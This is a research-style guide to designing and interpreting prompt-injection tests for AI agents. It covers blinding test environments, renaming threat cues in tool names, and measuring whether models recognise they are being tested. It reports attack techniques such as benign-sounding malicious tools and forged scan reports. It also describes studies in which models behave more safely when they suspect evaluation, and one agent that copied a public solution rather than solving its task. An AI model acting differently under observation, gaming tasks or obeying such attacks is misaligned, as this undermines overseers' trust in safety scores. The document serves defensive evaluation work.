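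None of this shows that permission text changes resistance to prompt injection, which the study treats as a separate problem. But the same concern applies to injection tests. Suppose the system prompt in the date-parser test says "Never send files outside this machine". An agent that reads the planted line and keeps the credentials private may only be obeying that instruction. If the deployed product has the same instruction in its prompt, it belongs in the test and the score is fair. If the tester added it, the deployed agent may do worse without it.

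### Blinding the environment

In a blinded clinical trial, patients don't know whether they are receiving the treatment, so that knowledge can't affect how they behave. Contrast Security proposes blinding agents in the same way, by removing signs of what the run is for. It recommends three practices:

- Give directories names such as "work", "repo" or "target" that say nothing about the experiment.
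- Replace revealing repository names with neutral aliases. A repository called "cve-2023-12345-reproduction" tells the agent which flaw to look for.
- Check what tools return during a run, and rename or redact anything that exposes the experiment.

An alias has to replace the original name everywhere. If the folder is now "billing-service" but the README, package settings and commit history still use the old name, the agent can see both, and the mismatch might attract more attention than the original name did. Redaction has a similar problem, because the model can tell from a marker such as "[REMOVED]" that somebody edited the output. A plausible substitute is usually better. The list that links aliases to real names should stay outside the workspace, where the agent can't open it.

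Tool names are harder to blind than directory names, because an agent needs a tool's name to understand what the tool does. Karamchandani and colleagues looked for neutral names, in the same form as the originals, for 32 of ASB's attack tools. They found candidates for 30, but only 10 passed a blind check of whether the new name still described the same function. They dropped that comparison. Renaming the directory "vulnfactory" to "work" didn't cause this problem, because the agent didn't need the directory name to do its job.

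Aliases also do little to disguise well-known public code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, a public software project. The task's identifier contained the hash of the public commit used to build the task. The agent cloned the public repository, searched its history for the solution and copied the finished files instead of solving the problem itself. The hash may not have led it there, since the project was easy to find anyway. In an injection test, an agent that recognised the repository could compare the test's README with the public one and spot the added line.

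The structure of a task can also reveal that it is a test. Schisler mentions targets that are suspiciously short and features that nothing else uses. Renaming can't remove these cues, but building the test on real work may help. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from recorded coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had a language model write the next user messages and tool results. Another model then compared the outcome with other real sessions and chose the more realistic of each pair.

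The continued sessions won 42% of these comparisons, and the original sessions they came from won 43%. Scenarios that a model had invented from scratch won only 29%. The 90 continued sessions came from just ten originals, and the model judging realism was not the agent under test. The tests also concerned agents that overstep their instructions, with no attacker involved. Even so, the gap suggests that a tester who plants an injection in a real repository with a real history will have fewer staged details to hide.

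Blinding is inconvenient for testers, because neutral paths are harder to remember and filtered output takes work to maintain. Even in a well-blinded test, an agent may not behave as it would in production. Schisler treats whether it does as a separate research question.

### What the agent's reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning trace can reveal a cue that the inventory missed. Lim and Neo gave agents a task that required editing a locked file. Kimi K3 wrote that the lock might be a "test/sandbox mechanism" and that an invented file hash looked like a "fake mocked value". A tester who reads these comments knows to replace the lock and the hash.

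Searching traces for the word "test" does not work well for coding agents because they routinely run tests. It can also miss relevant sentences, such as the one Contrast Security quotes from its coordinator, which contains neither "test" nor "evaluation". Words such as "intentional", "deliberate", "research", "simulated" and "mock" are more useful search terms, and someone should read each match in context.

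An agent's mention of a cue does not prove that the cue changed its behavior. The agent may wonder whether a file is fake and then act as it would have anyway. Such remarks also occur in ordinary work. A scan of Lim and Neo's 900 tests found five in which the model seemed unsure whether the situation was real, and none in which it said outright that it was being tested. The same scan flagged one of 100 genuine sessions. Testers should therefore scan some real sessions too, to learn how often the search finds a match when there is no test.

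Reasoning that never mentions a cue proves even less. A model can react to a folder name without writing about it, and some providers show only a summary of the reasoning or hide it entirely. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents take forbidden shortcuts, scored what the agents did to the environment rather than what they wrote, partly because written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision. A tester who finds no mention of "injection-tests" in 100 traces can learn whether the name affected the result only by changing it and running the attack again.

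## Renaming the cue and running the attack again

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the date-parser agent refuses a planted instruction because of its content or because of the name of the folder it is in. The tester can run the agent on every combination of two folder names and two README files. The folder is called either "injection-tests" or "billing-service", and the README contains either the harmful line about posting credentials or a harmless request to save the test log. The tester runs each combination 100 times and counts how often the agent refuses to follow the instruction in the README.

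The counts below are invented. They show three patterns the tester might find.

| Folder | README | Refusals follow the name | Refusals follow the content | The name adds suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| injection-tests | Harmful | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| injection-tests | Harmless | 88 | 4 | 4 |
| billing-service | Harmful | 12 | 89 | 55 |
| billing-service | Harmless | 10 | 3 | 3 |

A tester who ran only the first combination would see 90 refusals under every pattern and couldn't tell which one applied. If the refusals depend on the folder's name, the agent also refuses 88 harmless requests in "injection-tests", but only 12 of the harmful ones in "billing-service". If they depend on the content, changing the folder makes almost no difference.

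In the last column, the name makes the agent warier, but only of requests that are already suspicious. It adds 35 refusals for the harmful README and one for the harmless README. Comparing the harmless runs in the two folders would not show this, so a tester who can run only one extra combination should run the harmful file under the neutral name. The harmless runs are still useful because, without them, an agent that refuses every request in both folders would appear to be responding to the content.

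Real results are rarely this tidy, and with 100 runs per combination, a gap of a few refusals is well within chance.

### A crossed test on code review

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge whether code was secure. They used 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a security flaw and 435 benign counterparts. Each model saw the same code with a reassuring label and with an alarming one. The label described the code's author, the aim of the review or the result of an earlier check.

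When the label said an earlier analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE instead of SAFE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed code, but also 32 points more of the benign code. For Llama 3.3, the increases were 41 and 45 points. The VULNERABLE label made the models flag more code without making them better at telling flawed code from benign code. In the experiments on author labels, 49–55% of the code that models flagged was flawed, which is about what guessing would achieve, because half of the samples were flawed.

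Comparing only totals can hide the effect of a label. Claude found almost the same number of flaws whether the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer or to a junior developer, but it caught 12 flaws only under the junior's name and 15 only under the senior's. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but a tester who compared only the totals would miss them.

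The exact wording of a label can also reverse its effect. Mistral Small 3 flagged 9 percentage points less of the flawed code when the prompt said VULNERABLE than when it said SAFE. Shahriar and colleagues also tried milder labels, which said that the code had failed or passed its pre-merge checks. With these labels, the model flagged 22 points more of the flawed code when told that it had failed. A tester who tries only one pair of labels could get the direction of the effect wrong.

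These results show that a label can change a security judgment when the evidence stays the same. They don't measure resistance to prompt injection, because the models had no tools and gave a single verdict on each piece of code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) also found that framing affects code review, especially framing that presents the code as bug-free.

The effect of a label is much harder to separate from the effect of its content without a crossed design. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The words may have caused some of this gap, but a request that mentions a payload is also more likely to concern malware, so the models may have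 been reacting to the task. Together, these words and claims of authorisation alone predicted refusals little better than chance.

### What has to stay the same

Karamchandani and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, tested how names affect prompt-injection scores in 28,904 runs on ASB, MCPTox and AgentDojo. They divide a test case into six parts: the environment, the attacker's goal, the policy that defines a violation, the criterion for a successful attack, the method of scoring it, and what the agent sees. A threat-preserving change alters only what the agent sees.

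The effect of such a change is the attack success rate (ASR) after the change minus the ASR before it. For a benchmark *B*, a model *m* and a change *T*, this is

ASR(*T*(*B*), *m*) − ASR(*B*, *m*).

A positive result means the attack succeeded more often after the change. If the ASR rises from 20% to 30%, the effect is +10 percentage points.

In the date-parser test, renaming the folder is a threat-preserving change. Deleting the planted line would remove the attack, and replacing the credentials with a public version number would change the attacker's goal, so neither of those edits is threat-preserving. Karamchandani and colleagues applied the same rule to one of their own ASB variants, which made the user's tasks more concrete. The variant raised the ASR without refusals on GPT-5-mini by 4.44 points, but they used it only as a diagnostic because it changed the task.

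Renaming a cue can change its meaning even when the threat stays the same, as when DNSPoisoning becomes DNSConfiguration. A change in attack success rate (ASR) therefore shows that the score depends on the name, but not necessarily that the agent has a fault.

The researchers made three kinds of change.

| Change | Example | What a shift in ASR could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling only | DNSPoisoning to DNS_Poisoning | Formatting affects the agent, or the score is noisy |
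| Neutral wording | read_file to fetch_file | The choice of words matters even without a threat |
| Threat wording | DNSPoisoning to DNSConfiguration | Threat words matter, if neutral changes have less effect |

The inference in the last row is weaker than it looks, because a threatening name and a neutral one can also differ in length and form. These differences mattered on MCPTox.

### Fixing the names before seeing results

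A tester who keeps trying names will eventually find one that changes the score, if only by luck. To prevent this, Karamchandani and colleagues generated every altered test case from a fixed list of substitutions, saved it and computed its hash, which any later edit would have changed. They chose names by form, token count and a fixed list of threat words, never by how a model responded.

In all the threat-preserving comparisons, they also kept the same tool order, other fields, task text and starting environment. Where the scoring rule relied on a fixed piece of text, they checked that the text was identical byte for byte in every version.

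After seeing the first MCPTox results, the researchers added a set of neutral names that matched the threatening ones in form. They fixed the names and the analysis before running any models on them, and they state in their write-up that the earlier results prompted the addition. Such a follow-up can still be good evidence, but readers need to know that it was not part of the original plan.

A small team can do the same by committing the altered files to version control and recording the hash before the first run. It should also write down which comparison will be the main one.

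### ASB: removing threatening names

Karamchandani and colleagues gave 32 of ASB's 36 attack tools more neutral names. They left the other four names unchanged because they contained no threat wording. Each model completed 540 runs on each version of the benchmark, with five tasks per tool and three runs per task.

The neutral names raised both ASB's native ASR, which counts every run in which the agent calls the attack tool, and a committed ASR, which excludes any of those runs in which the agent also refuses.

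| Model and measure | Original names | Neutral names | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, committed | 36.67% | 48.34% | +11.67 (4.44 to 19.07) |
| GPT-5-mini, native | 47.59% | 61.66% | +14.07 (5.56 to 23.70) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, committed | 20.85% | 34.06% | +13.21 (6.33 to 21.10) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, native | 22.97% | 36.02% | +13.05 (6.26 to 21.03) |

Both measures rose because the agents called the attack tool more often under its new name. If the original names had only led agents to add a refusal while still making the call, the native ASR would have stayed the same.

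The intervals are wide because the runs are not independent. Runs that use the same attack tool share its name, so the 540 runs give evidence about the names of only 36 tools. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole tools instead of individual runs. The data are consistent with a true effect of anywhere from about 4 to 19 points on GPT-5-mini's committed ASR.

Changing only the spelling had no clear effect on either model, and neutral descriptions alone had no clear effect on the committed ASR. Making both the names and the descriptions neutral raised the committed ASR by 13.15 points on GPT-5-mini and 14.85 on Haiku, only slightly more than changing the names alone. With neutral descriptions alone on Haiku, the native ASR rose by 3.28 points while the committed ASR fell by 1.16. The interval for the native ASR only just excludes zero, so this is weak evidence, but it shows how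 one measure can suggest an effect that the other does not.

No single tool produced the main result. When the researchers left out each tool in turn, the effect on committed ASR stayed between 9.90 and 12.95 points for GPT-5-mini and between 11.19 and 14.40 for Haiku. Failed runs didn't explain the result either. Haiku failed to produce a usable plan in 5.9% of runs with the neutral names, compared with 4.1% without them. The effect was 12.04 points when every failure was counted as an unsuccessful attack and 13.89 when every failure was counted as a successful one.

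It is less clear why the new names had this effect. They are shorter, averaging 2.83 tokens instead of 3.47 under a tokenizer for OpenAI models, and they may make the tools look more useful. ASB's injected instruction also names the attack tool, so renaming the tool changed the instruction too. The agent may have reacted to the name in the tool list, the name in the instruction, or both.

The ASB result shows that names affect the score, but not that threat words are the reason. Neutral names with the same form as the originals could have helped identify the reason, but the researchers dropped that control because too few of the names still described the same function.

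### MCPTox: adding threatening names

MCPTox allowed the reverse experiment, because most of its poisoned tools already have neutral names. Karamchandani and colleagues gave the tools threatening names and left the malicious instruction in each description unchanged. They used only 203 of the benchmark's 1,348 cases, because those were the ones their scoring program could check automatically. These cases don't represent MCPTox's categories evenly.

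On GPT-5-mini, the threatening names lowered the ASR from 32.02% to 21.02%. The table shows how this compares with the other changes.

| New names on GPT-5-mini | Change in ASR, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | −11.00 | −15.60 to −6.57 |
| Neutral, matched to the explicit threat in form | −8.54 | −12.48 to −4.76 |
| Milder threat | −2.96 | −7.22 to +1.15 |
| Neutral, first unmatched set | −2.96 | −7.22 to +1.31 |
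| Neutral, second unmatched set | −2.30 | −6.73 to +1.97 |

The explicit threats lowered the ASR by 8.37 points more than the unmatched neutral names did. Of the ten comparisons the researchers formally tested, five for each model, only this one remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. Without the matched names, this result would have looked like strong evidence that threat words lower the ASR.

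But the threatening names were also longer than the originals, had more parts and used different casing. Neutral names that matched the threatening ones in length, token count and casing lowered the ASR by 8.54 points, most of the 11.00-point drop. The remaining 2.46 points could easily be chance, with an interval from −5.58 to +0.66. Threat words were not necessary for most of the effect on GPT-5-mini, although they may have contributed a little.

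The study does not establish which feature of the longer names mattered. An attack on MCPTox can succeed without the agent calling the renamed tool, so reluctance to call that tool is not an obvious explanation. The name may instead change how closely the agent attends to the description next to it, but nobody has tested this.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, the threatening names lowered ASR from 9.03% to 4.92%, while the matched neutral names lowered it by only 0.16 points. This looks more like a reaction to threat words, but the difference between the two sets of names did not remain significant after correction. Haiku's ASR also started so low that it had little room to fall. The researchers matched token counts with a tokenizer that may not count tokens exactly as Haiku's does.

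Two of the study's spelling-only versions were identical byte for byte, so any difference between their results came from run-to-run variation. On GPT-5-mini, one lowered the ASR by 0.99 points and the other by 3.12. The milder threats and the unmatched neutral names produced changes of about this size, so those results are hard to tell from noise.

### AgentDojo: a small effect and a puzzle

Because AgentDojo has no malicious tool to rename, Karamchandani and colleagues added threat wording to the name and description of a tool that the attack needed. The attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini went from 22.74% to 22.24%, a change of −0.50 points (interval −3.65 to +2.51). When they added threat wording to a tool that the attack did not need, the rate changed by +0.88 points. Both changes were within chance.

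The interval allows for a small effect but rules out one as large as those on ASB. The cause of the difference is uncertain because AgentDojo's attacks work differently and the researchers also tested it with a different model. They suggest that names may matter more when a benchmark explicitly presents a harmful capability to the agent.

The renaming may have affected ordinary work. On tasks that required the renamed tool, the agent's completion rate fell from 33.93% to 28.57%, a drop of 5.36 points with an interval from 0.71 to 10.00. The agent called the tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs both before and after the change, so the drop was not simply a result of avoiding the tool.

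But completion of the other tasks rose by 5.24 points, with an interval from 3.51 to 7.03, even though they did not use the renamed tool. Karamchandani and colleagues take this as a sign of unexplained variation, such as a change in the model behind the API during the study, and treat the drop as suggestive only. They had randomised the order of the versions within each repetition, which should have reduced the effect of such a change. The new name also remained visible in the agent's tool list on the other tasks, so it could have affected them. Either way, the rise on tasks that should not have changed is a good reason to distrust a drop of about the same size, and a tester who had looked only at the tasks that used the tool would have missed that rise.

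All three models in the study are small, and GPT-5-mini ran with low reasoning effort. Larger models might depend less on names or infer more from them. The researchers also didn't test whether changing names would alter the ranking of models or defences, which is what many readers of a benchmark want to know.

### Choosing control names for a folder or file

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why one control name may not be enough. The researchers renamed variables and functions in code that coding agents then had to complete, and measured how often the finished code contained a particular security flaw. Averaged over six agents, the flaw appeared in 31.1% of the completions they could analyse when the names were crafted to encourage it, compared with 11.8% when the names were random and 6.6% when they were neutral.

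The meaning of the names clearly mattered, but random names had some effect too. In Claude Code, 60% of completions used weak cryptography with random names, compared with 70% with crafted names and 20% with neutral ones. A tester who compared crafted names only with random ones would have concluded that meaning made little difference in that case.

Chang and colleagues report a rate of zero for the original code because they kept only files that had produced no such flaw in ten trial completions. A file can pass ten trials and still fail the eleventh, so some of the 6.6% with neutral names might have occurred without any renaming. To measure the effect of neutral names, they would have needed to rerun the original files alongside the renamed ones. Likewise, a tester who selects injection cases because the agent resisted them should rerun the original versions. Otherwise, some of the apparent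 effect of a new name may be ordinary variation.

For the date-parser test, a reasonable set of folder names would be:

- injection-tests, the original, which the tester runs as two separate arms to measure noise
- injection_tests, which changes only the spelling
- inventory-tests, a neutral name with the same length and casing
- docs, a short neutral name

The tester should also check that "inventory-tests" has the same number of tokens as the original name in the tested model's tokenizer. If the ASR changes by a similar amount with "inventory-tests" and "docs", the word "injection" is the likely cause. If it changes only with "docs", the cause is probably something the two longer names share, such as length or the word "tests". If the two arms with the original name differ from each other as much as the other arms do, the tester needs more runs to draw any conclusion.

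A matched control failed for ASB's tools, but it is possible here because a folder's name doesn't have to describe a function. The tester can keep the list of names short by starting with the cues marked as most suspicious in the inventory.

### Who chooses the name

One objection to renaming is that a tool's name is legitimate evidence. A sensible engineer who found DNSPoisoning in a list of tools would refuse to run it, and nobody would call that refusal an artefact. On this view, a tester who renames the tool DNSConfiguration removes a real warning and then blames the agent for missing it. Most names in ordinary software are also accurate, and an agent that ignored them would be worse at its job.

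An attacker who chooses a tool's name will choose a harmless-sounding one. *MalTool* (2026) describes earlier attacks on agents in which the attackers wrote tool names and descriptions to look benign or useful. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) considers an attacker who tries to make a malicious tool's description indistinguishable from a benign one. An agent that refuses DNSPoisoning has behaved correctly, but its refusal is weak evidence of how it would treat the tools these attackers would offer it.

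An attacker can also exploit an agent's trust in labels. In a simulated code-review system, Shahriar and colleagues forged a reassuring report from an earlier scan and information about a code change. The forgeries suppressed up to 97% of the model's previous detections of flaws.

The reply is convincing for ASB, where the attacker supplies the tool, but it doesn't apply to every label. The right test depends on who would choose the name in real use.

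| Who chooses the name | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | A tool that the attacker publishes | Several harmless names |
| The tester | The folder that holds the test files | Names that occur in ordinary use |
| The owner of the real system | A company tool called delete_customer | The real name |

The objection is strongest in the last case. If every user of the real system will have a tool called delete_customer and an attacker can't rename it, any caution the name produces is part of the system's real security. A test with a milder name would measure a system that nobody uses. Some cases fall in between, such as a tool store that might reject misleading names when it reviews submissions. The tester should then use names that would pass the review.

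For cases where the attacker controls the name, Karamchandani and colleagues recommend reporting both the highest ASR across the names tested and the size of the change. By that standard, results with ASB's original names are about 12 to 13 points below the committed ASR an attacker could achieve. The neutral names were not designed to be as persuasive as possible, so a determined attacker might achieve an even higher ASR.

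The highest of several results is probably partly due to luck, though. A tester who tries ten names should rerun the attack with the most successful one and report the ASR from the new runs.

An attacker who controls the name benefits whether a new name works by looking harmless or by looking useful. A tester who wants to know how well the attack can work therefore doesn't need to separate the two, but does need the matched control to claim that the agent recognises threats.

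## Checking whether the agent took the run for a test

Renaming a folder can show that a score depends on the name, but not why. An agent might be more careful in a folder called "injection-tests" because the name suggests danger or because it suggests a test. An agent that is careful only when it suspects a test will be less careful in ordinary work.

### Three claims that need different evidence

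It is easy to confuse the claims that a model can recognise a test, that it says so, and that it behaves differently as a result.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell tests from real use | It separates the two better than chance when both come in the same formats | It calls most tests "tests", but nobody asked it about real sessions |
| The model says it is in a test | Remarks in its reasoning or reply, counted under a stated rule | A signal inside the model that never appears in its text |
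| Its behaviour changes because of this | Behaviour shifts when the tester changes how test-like the run seems and nothing else | A remark about testing followed by a refusal |

When an agent remarks that it may be in a test and then refuses a request, the remark can give a misleading picture of how suspicion affects its behavior. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave harmful requests to three open reasoning models. One of them, QwQ-32B, carried out 16.4% of the requests when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 38.8% when it did not. Abdelnabi and Salem believe this gap arose because the requests that raised no suspicion were less harmful, not because suspicion made the model safer. When they altered the model so that it reasoned about tests more often, it carried out 56.3% of the harmful requests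 in a separate set of tasks, instead of 36.2%.

A model's behaviour can also change without any remark about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed (*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, 2026). The models then scored as safer on the same safety benchmarks, although they never said that they were in a test. Such training might also make a model more cautious in general, so the scores alone don't prove that the models recognised the benchmarks.

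### Asking the model afterwards

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), an early study of the question. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best models reached about 0.83 and people about 0.92, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

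*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test with 37 open models on 500 chat transcripts. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 beat chance. The study then used a set of prompts by Devbunova in which both tests and real requests appear in two formats, as benchmark questions and as casual messages. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because they had been recognising the layout of a benchmark question. No open model scored above 0.622 once layout stopped being a clue.

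The original result is still useful to a tester, because an agent that reacts to the layout of benchmarks will also react to it in an injection test. The tester can remove that layout, but an agent that infers the purpose of the run from many small details would be much harder to fool.

The question can also create the suspicion it is meant to measure. A model that has just read "Was this a test?" will look for signs of one, and may find them in a transcript that raised no doubts during the run. Instructions given before the run can have a similar effect. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, found that awareness of being tested disappeared when the system prompt no longer included metacognitive instructions, which tell a model to reflect on its own thinking. An injection test whose system prompt tells the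 agent to think about its situation may therefore produce awareness that the deployed agent would not have.

The tester should question the agent only after the run has ended, in a copy of the conversation, so that the questions can't affect the agent's actions. Open questions should come before any mention of testing. The tester should also ask the same questions after real sessions. If the agent says "test" after 80 of 100 test runs but also after 75 of 100 real sessions, its answers are weak evidence that it recognized the tests.

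Even a clear difference shows only that the model can recognize a test when asked. While fixing the parser, it may not have considered whether the run was a test.

### Counting remarks the model makes unprompted

Reading the agent's reasoning avoids asking it a leading question, but the number of responses counted as test-aware depends heavily on the grader. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three responses to each. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0.

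When the researchers also had the responses scored from 0 to 100, roughly 57–67% of those from the fully trained Olmo 3 models scored above zero, compared with about 3–6% on the original scale. Part of the gap is probably because the judge using the original scale had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt. A reported awareness rate therefore means little without the judge's instructions, and rates from different developers are comparable only if their judges had the same instructions.

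An agent's behavior also depends on what it thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its limits. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the prompt for a test of ability. In the date-parser test, an agent could well obey the planted line if it thinks "they want to see whether I can follow the README", but would probably refuse if it thinks "they want to see whether I leak the key". A tester who counts both remarks as awareness might find no average effect, even though awareness changed many runs.

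To test whether a remark about being evaluated changes behaviour, researchers can insert one into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. According to the summary by Heidari and colleagues, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that this had little effect on open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. Bharadwaj reports a broader claim from Aranguri and Bloom's study, that newer open models mention evaluation more often and that this inflates their measured safety. An inserted sentence, however, may not influence a model in the same way as a conclusion the model reached itself.

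Researchers have also looked for awareness that a model never puts into words:

- UK AISI's *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* used models that earlier researchers had trained to believe they should add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, whenever they are in an evaluation. Extra type hints then reveal that the model has noticed the test, even if its reasoning doesn't mention one.
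- Aranguri, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, measures how probable the model finds a sentence about being tested at various points in its response, whether or not it would have written that sentence.

The type-hint method works only on models trained for it, so it can be used to check other methods but not to test a commercial agent. Reading probabilities requires access that some providers don't give. It also measures how likely the model is to mention a test, which is different from whether the model acts on that thought.

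### Rewriting the test to look like real use

If awareness changes behaviour, making a test look more like real use should change the score. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests for an agent with one tool. In a typical pair, one request asked for a fake transcript from Stanford University and the other asked for one from "Test University". They counted a run as compliance if the model called the tool with the forged content. QwQ-32B complied with 36.2% of the requests that used real names and 69.7% of those that used invented ones.

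This large gap is hard to interpret because the rewrite changed the stakes along with the appearance. A transcript from a nonexistent university can deceive few people, so a model could reasonably object to it less even if it didn't take the request for a test. Replacing a dummy key with a realistic one in an injection test creates the same problem. The agent may become more careful because the run looks real, or because a leak would now do harm. Both reasons would also apply in deployment, so the realistic version gives a better estimate of the ASR, but it can't separate the effect of test awareness from the effect of higher stakes.

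Telling a model that a situation is real doesn't isolate the effect of test awareness. Nayan and colleagues added such a sentence to 200 harmful requests and ran them on 35 models. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2%. But it also fell, to 13.2%, when the added sentence said instead that a grader would assess the response. If the only effect were that models behave better in tests, the first sentence should have raised compliance and the second should have lowered it. Perhaps any mention of stakes makes a model more careful. Testers also need to run the requests with neither sentence, because comparing only the two framed versions would show a difference of one percentage point and suggest that framing hardly matters.

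These effects appeared only when a language model judged compliance. With keyword scoring, compliance was between 17.3% and 17.9% in all three versions.

The measured effect also depends on which outcome is counted. In an experiment with one small reasoning model and 2,587 pairs of requests, Nayan and colleagues found that outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the request was hypothetical, while compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals had become ambiguous answers, so the drop in refusals did not reflect a rise in harmful behaviour.

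Rewriting a task can also damage it unnoticed. Devbunova had a language model turn ordinary chat requests into benchmark questions, but it sometimes filled in the answers. A detector trained to recognise tests flagged 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions with those answers present and 94–95% after she removed them, so the answers had hidden much of the effect. Even neutral paraphrasing can do harm. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions that ask a model whether it is in a test, 13 of 36 models answered significantly less accurately.

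In the date-parser test, the rewrite should preserve the threat, and the agent should fix the bug equally often in clean runs of both versions. A third version, reworded by about the same amount but no more realistic than the original, would show how much of any change in results comes from rewording alone.

Changing one feature of a test at a time gives a clearer answer than rewriting the whole test. According to Heidari and colleagues, *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with paired safety and capability tasks in which researchers can switch individual test-like features on and off. Li and colleagues also separately measure how easily a task can be recognised as a test and how inclined a model is to act on that recognition. The models were more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. Injection tests are safety evaluations,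 so this sensitivity could affect their results, although the study doesn't show how much an injection score would change.

### Altering the signal inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can leave the prompt alone and try to change what the model makes of it. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. If these differ consistently between tests and real use, a researcher can push them one way or the other and see whether the behaviour follows. Heidari and colleagues worked as follows:

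1. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".
2. They recorded the activations *a* at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences within pairs, *v* = (1/16) Σ (*a*real − *a*test). The result is a direction that points from tests towards real use.
3. They checked whether this direction separated other test prompts from real ones. In all six models, it did so with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.
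4. While the model was writing, they added *αc* to its activations, where *c* is the same direction scaled to the usual size of the activations and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model towards "test".

Pushing the signal towards "test" made the models mention evaluation more, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But without such a push, the signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention evaluation. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and was mostly no better than that of a random direction. So a tester can't assume that a model with the signal will mention a test, or that a model that doesn't mention one lacks the signal.

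Heidari and colleagues measured models' remarks but did not measure safety. Abdelnabi and Salem measured whether models carried out harmful requests. They trained a detector on passages of reasoning that mentioned testing and edited the parts of the model that best matched what the detector had learned. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model and request | Unaltered | Pushed towards awareness | Pushed away from it |
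|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real names | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B, invented names | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, real names | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, invented names | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real names | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, invented names | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more with harmful requests when edited to reason more about tests, while Qwen3 complied much more when edited to reason about them less. The researchers take the Qwen3 result as a sign that hidden awareness of being tested had been limiting its compliance. But editing Qwen3 to be more aware also raised its compliance slightly. An edit that weakens a model's refusals in general could produce the same pattern, so awareness may not be the whole explanation. On two other sets of harmful requests, where a language model judged the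 answers, the edits made no significant difference to compliance.

Pushing the model in a random direction by the same amount helps rule out general damage to the model as the cause of a change in its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues included this control when they altered Llama 3.1 8B. Their push changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and random pushes had no such effect. The model became safer when they pushed it towards "real use" and less safe when they pushed it towards "test".

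Anthropic's Claude models seem to react the other way. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention evaluation much less and misbehave more. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

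This is particularly difficult to apply to prompt injection, because a feature for suspicious content might help a model recognise both tests and planted instructions. If a researcher suppresses that feature and the agent then obeys more injections, the agent may have stopped suspecting a test or stopped noticing attacks. Strong changes to a feature can also break the model. Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing, which a careless scorer would count as resistance.

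The direction depends on the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing real use, while keeping the tasks identical. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Across different wordings, the similarity was only 0.37. Changing only the description of real use could make test awareness appear to rise with model size (a correlation of +0.94) or fall with it (−0.82) in the same four models.

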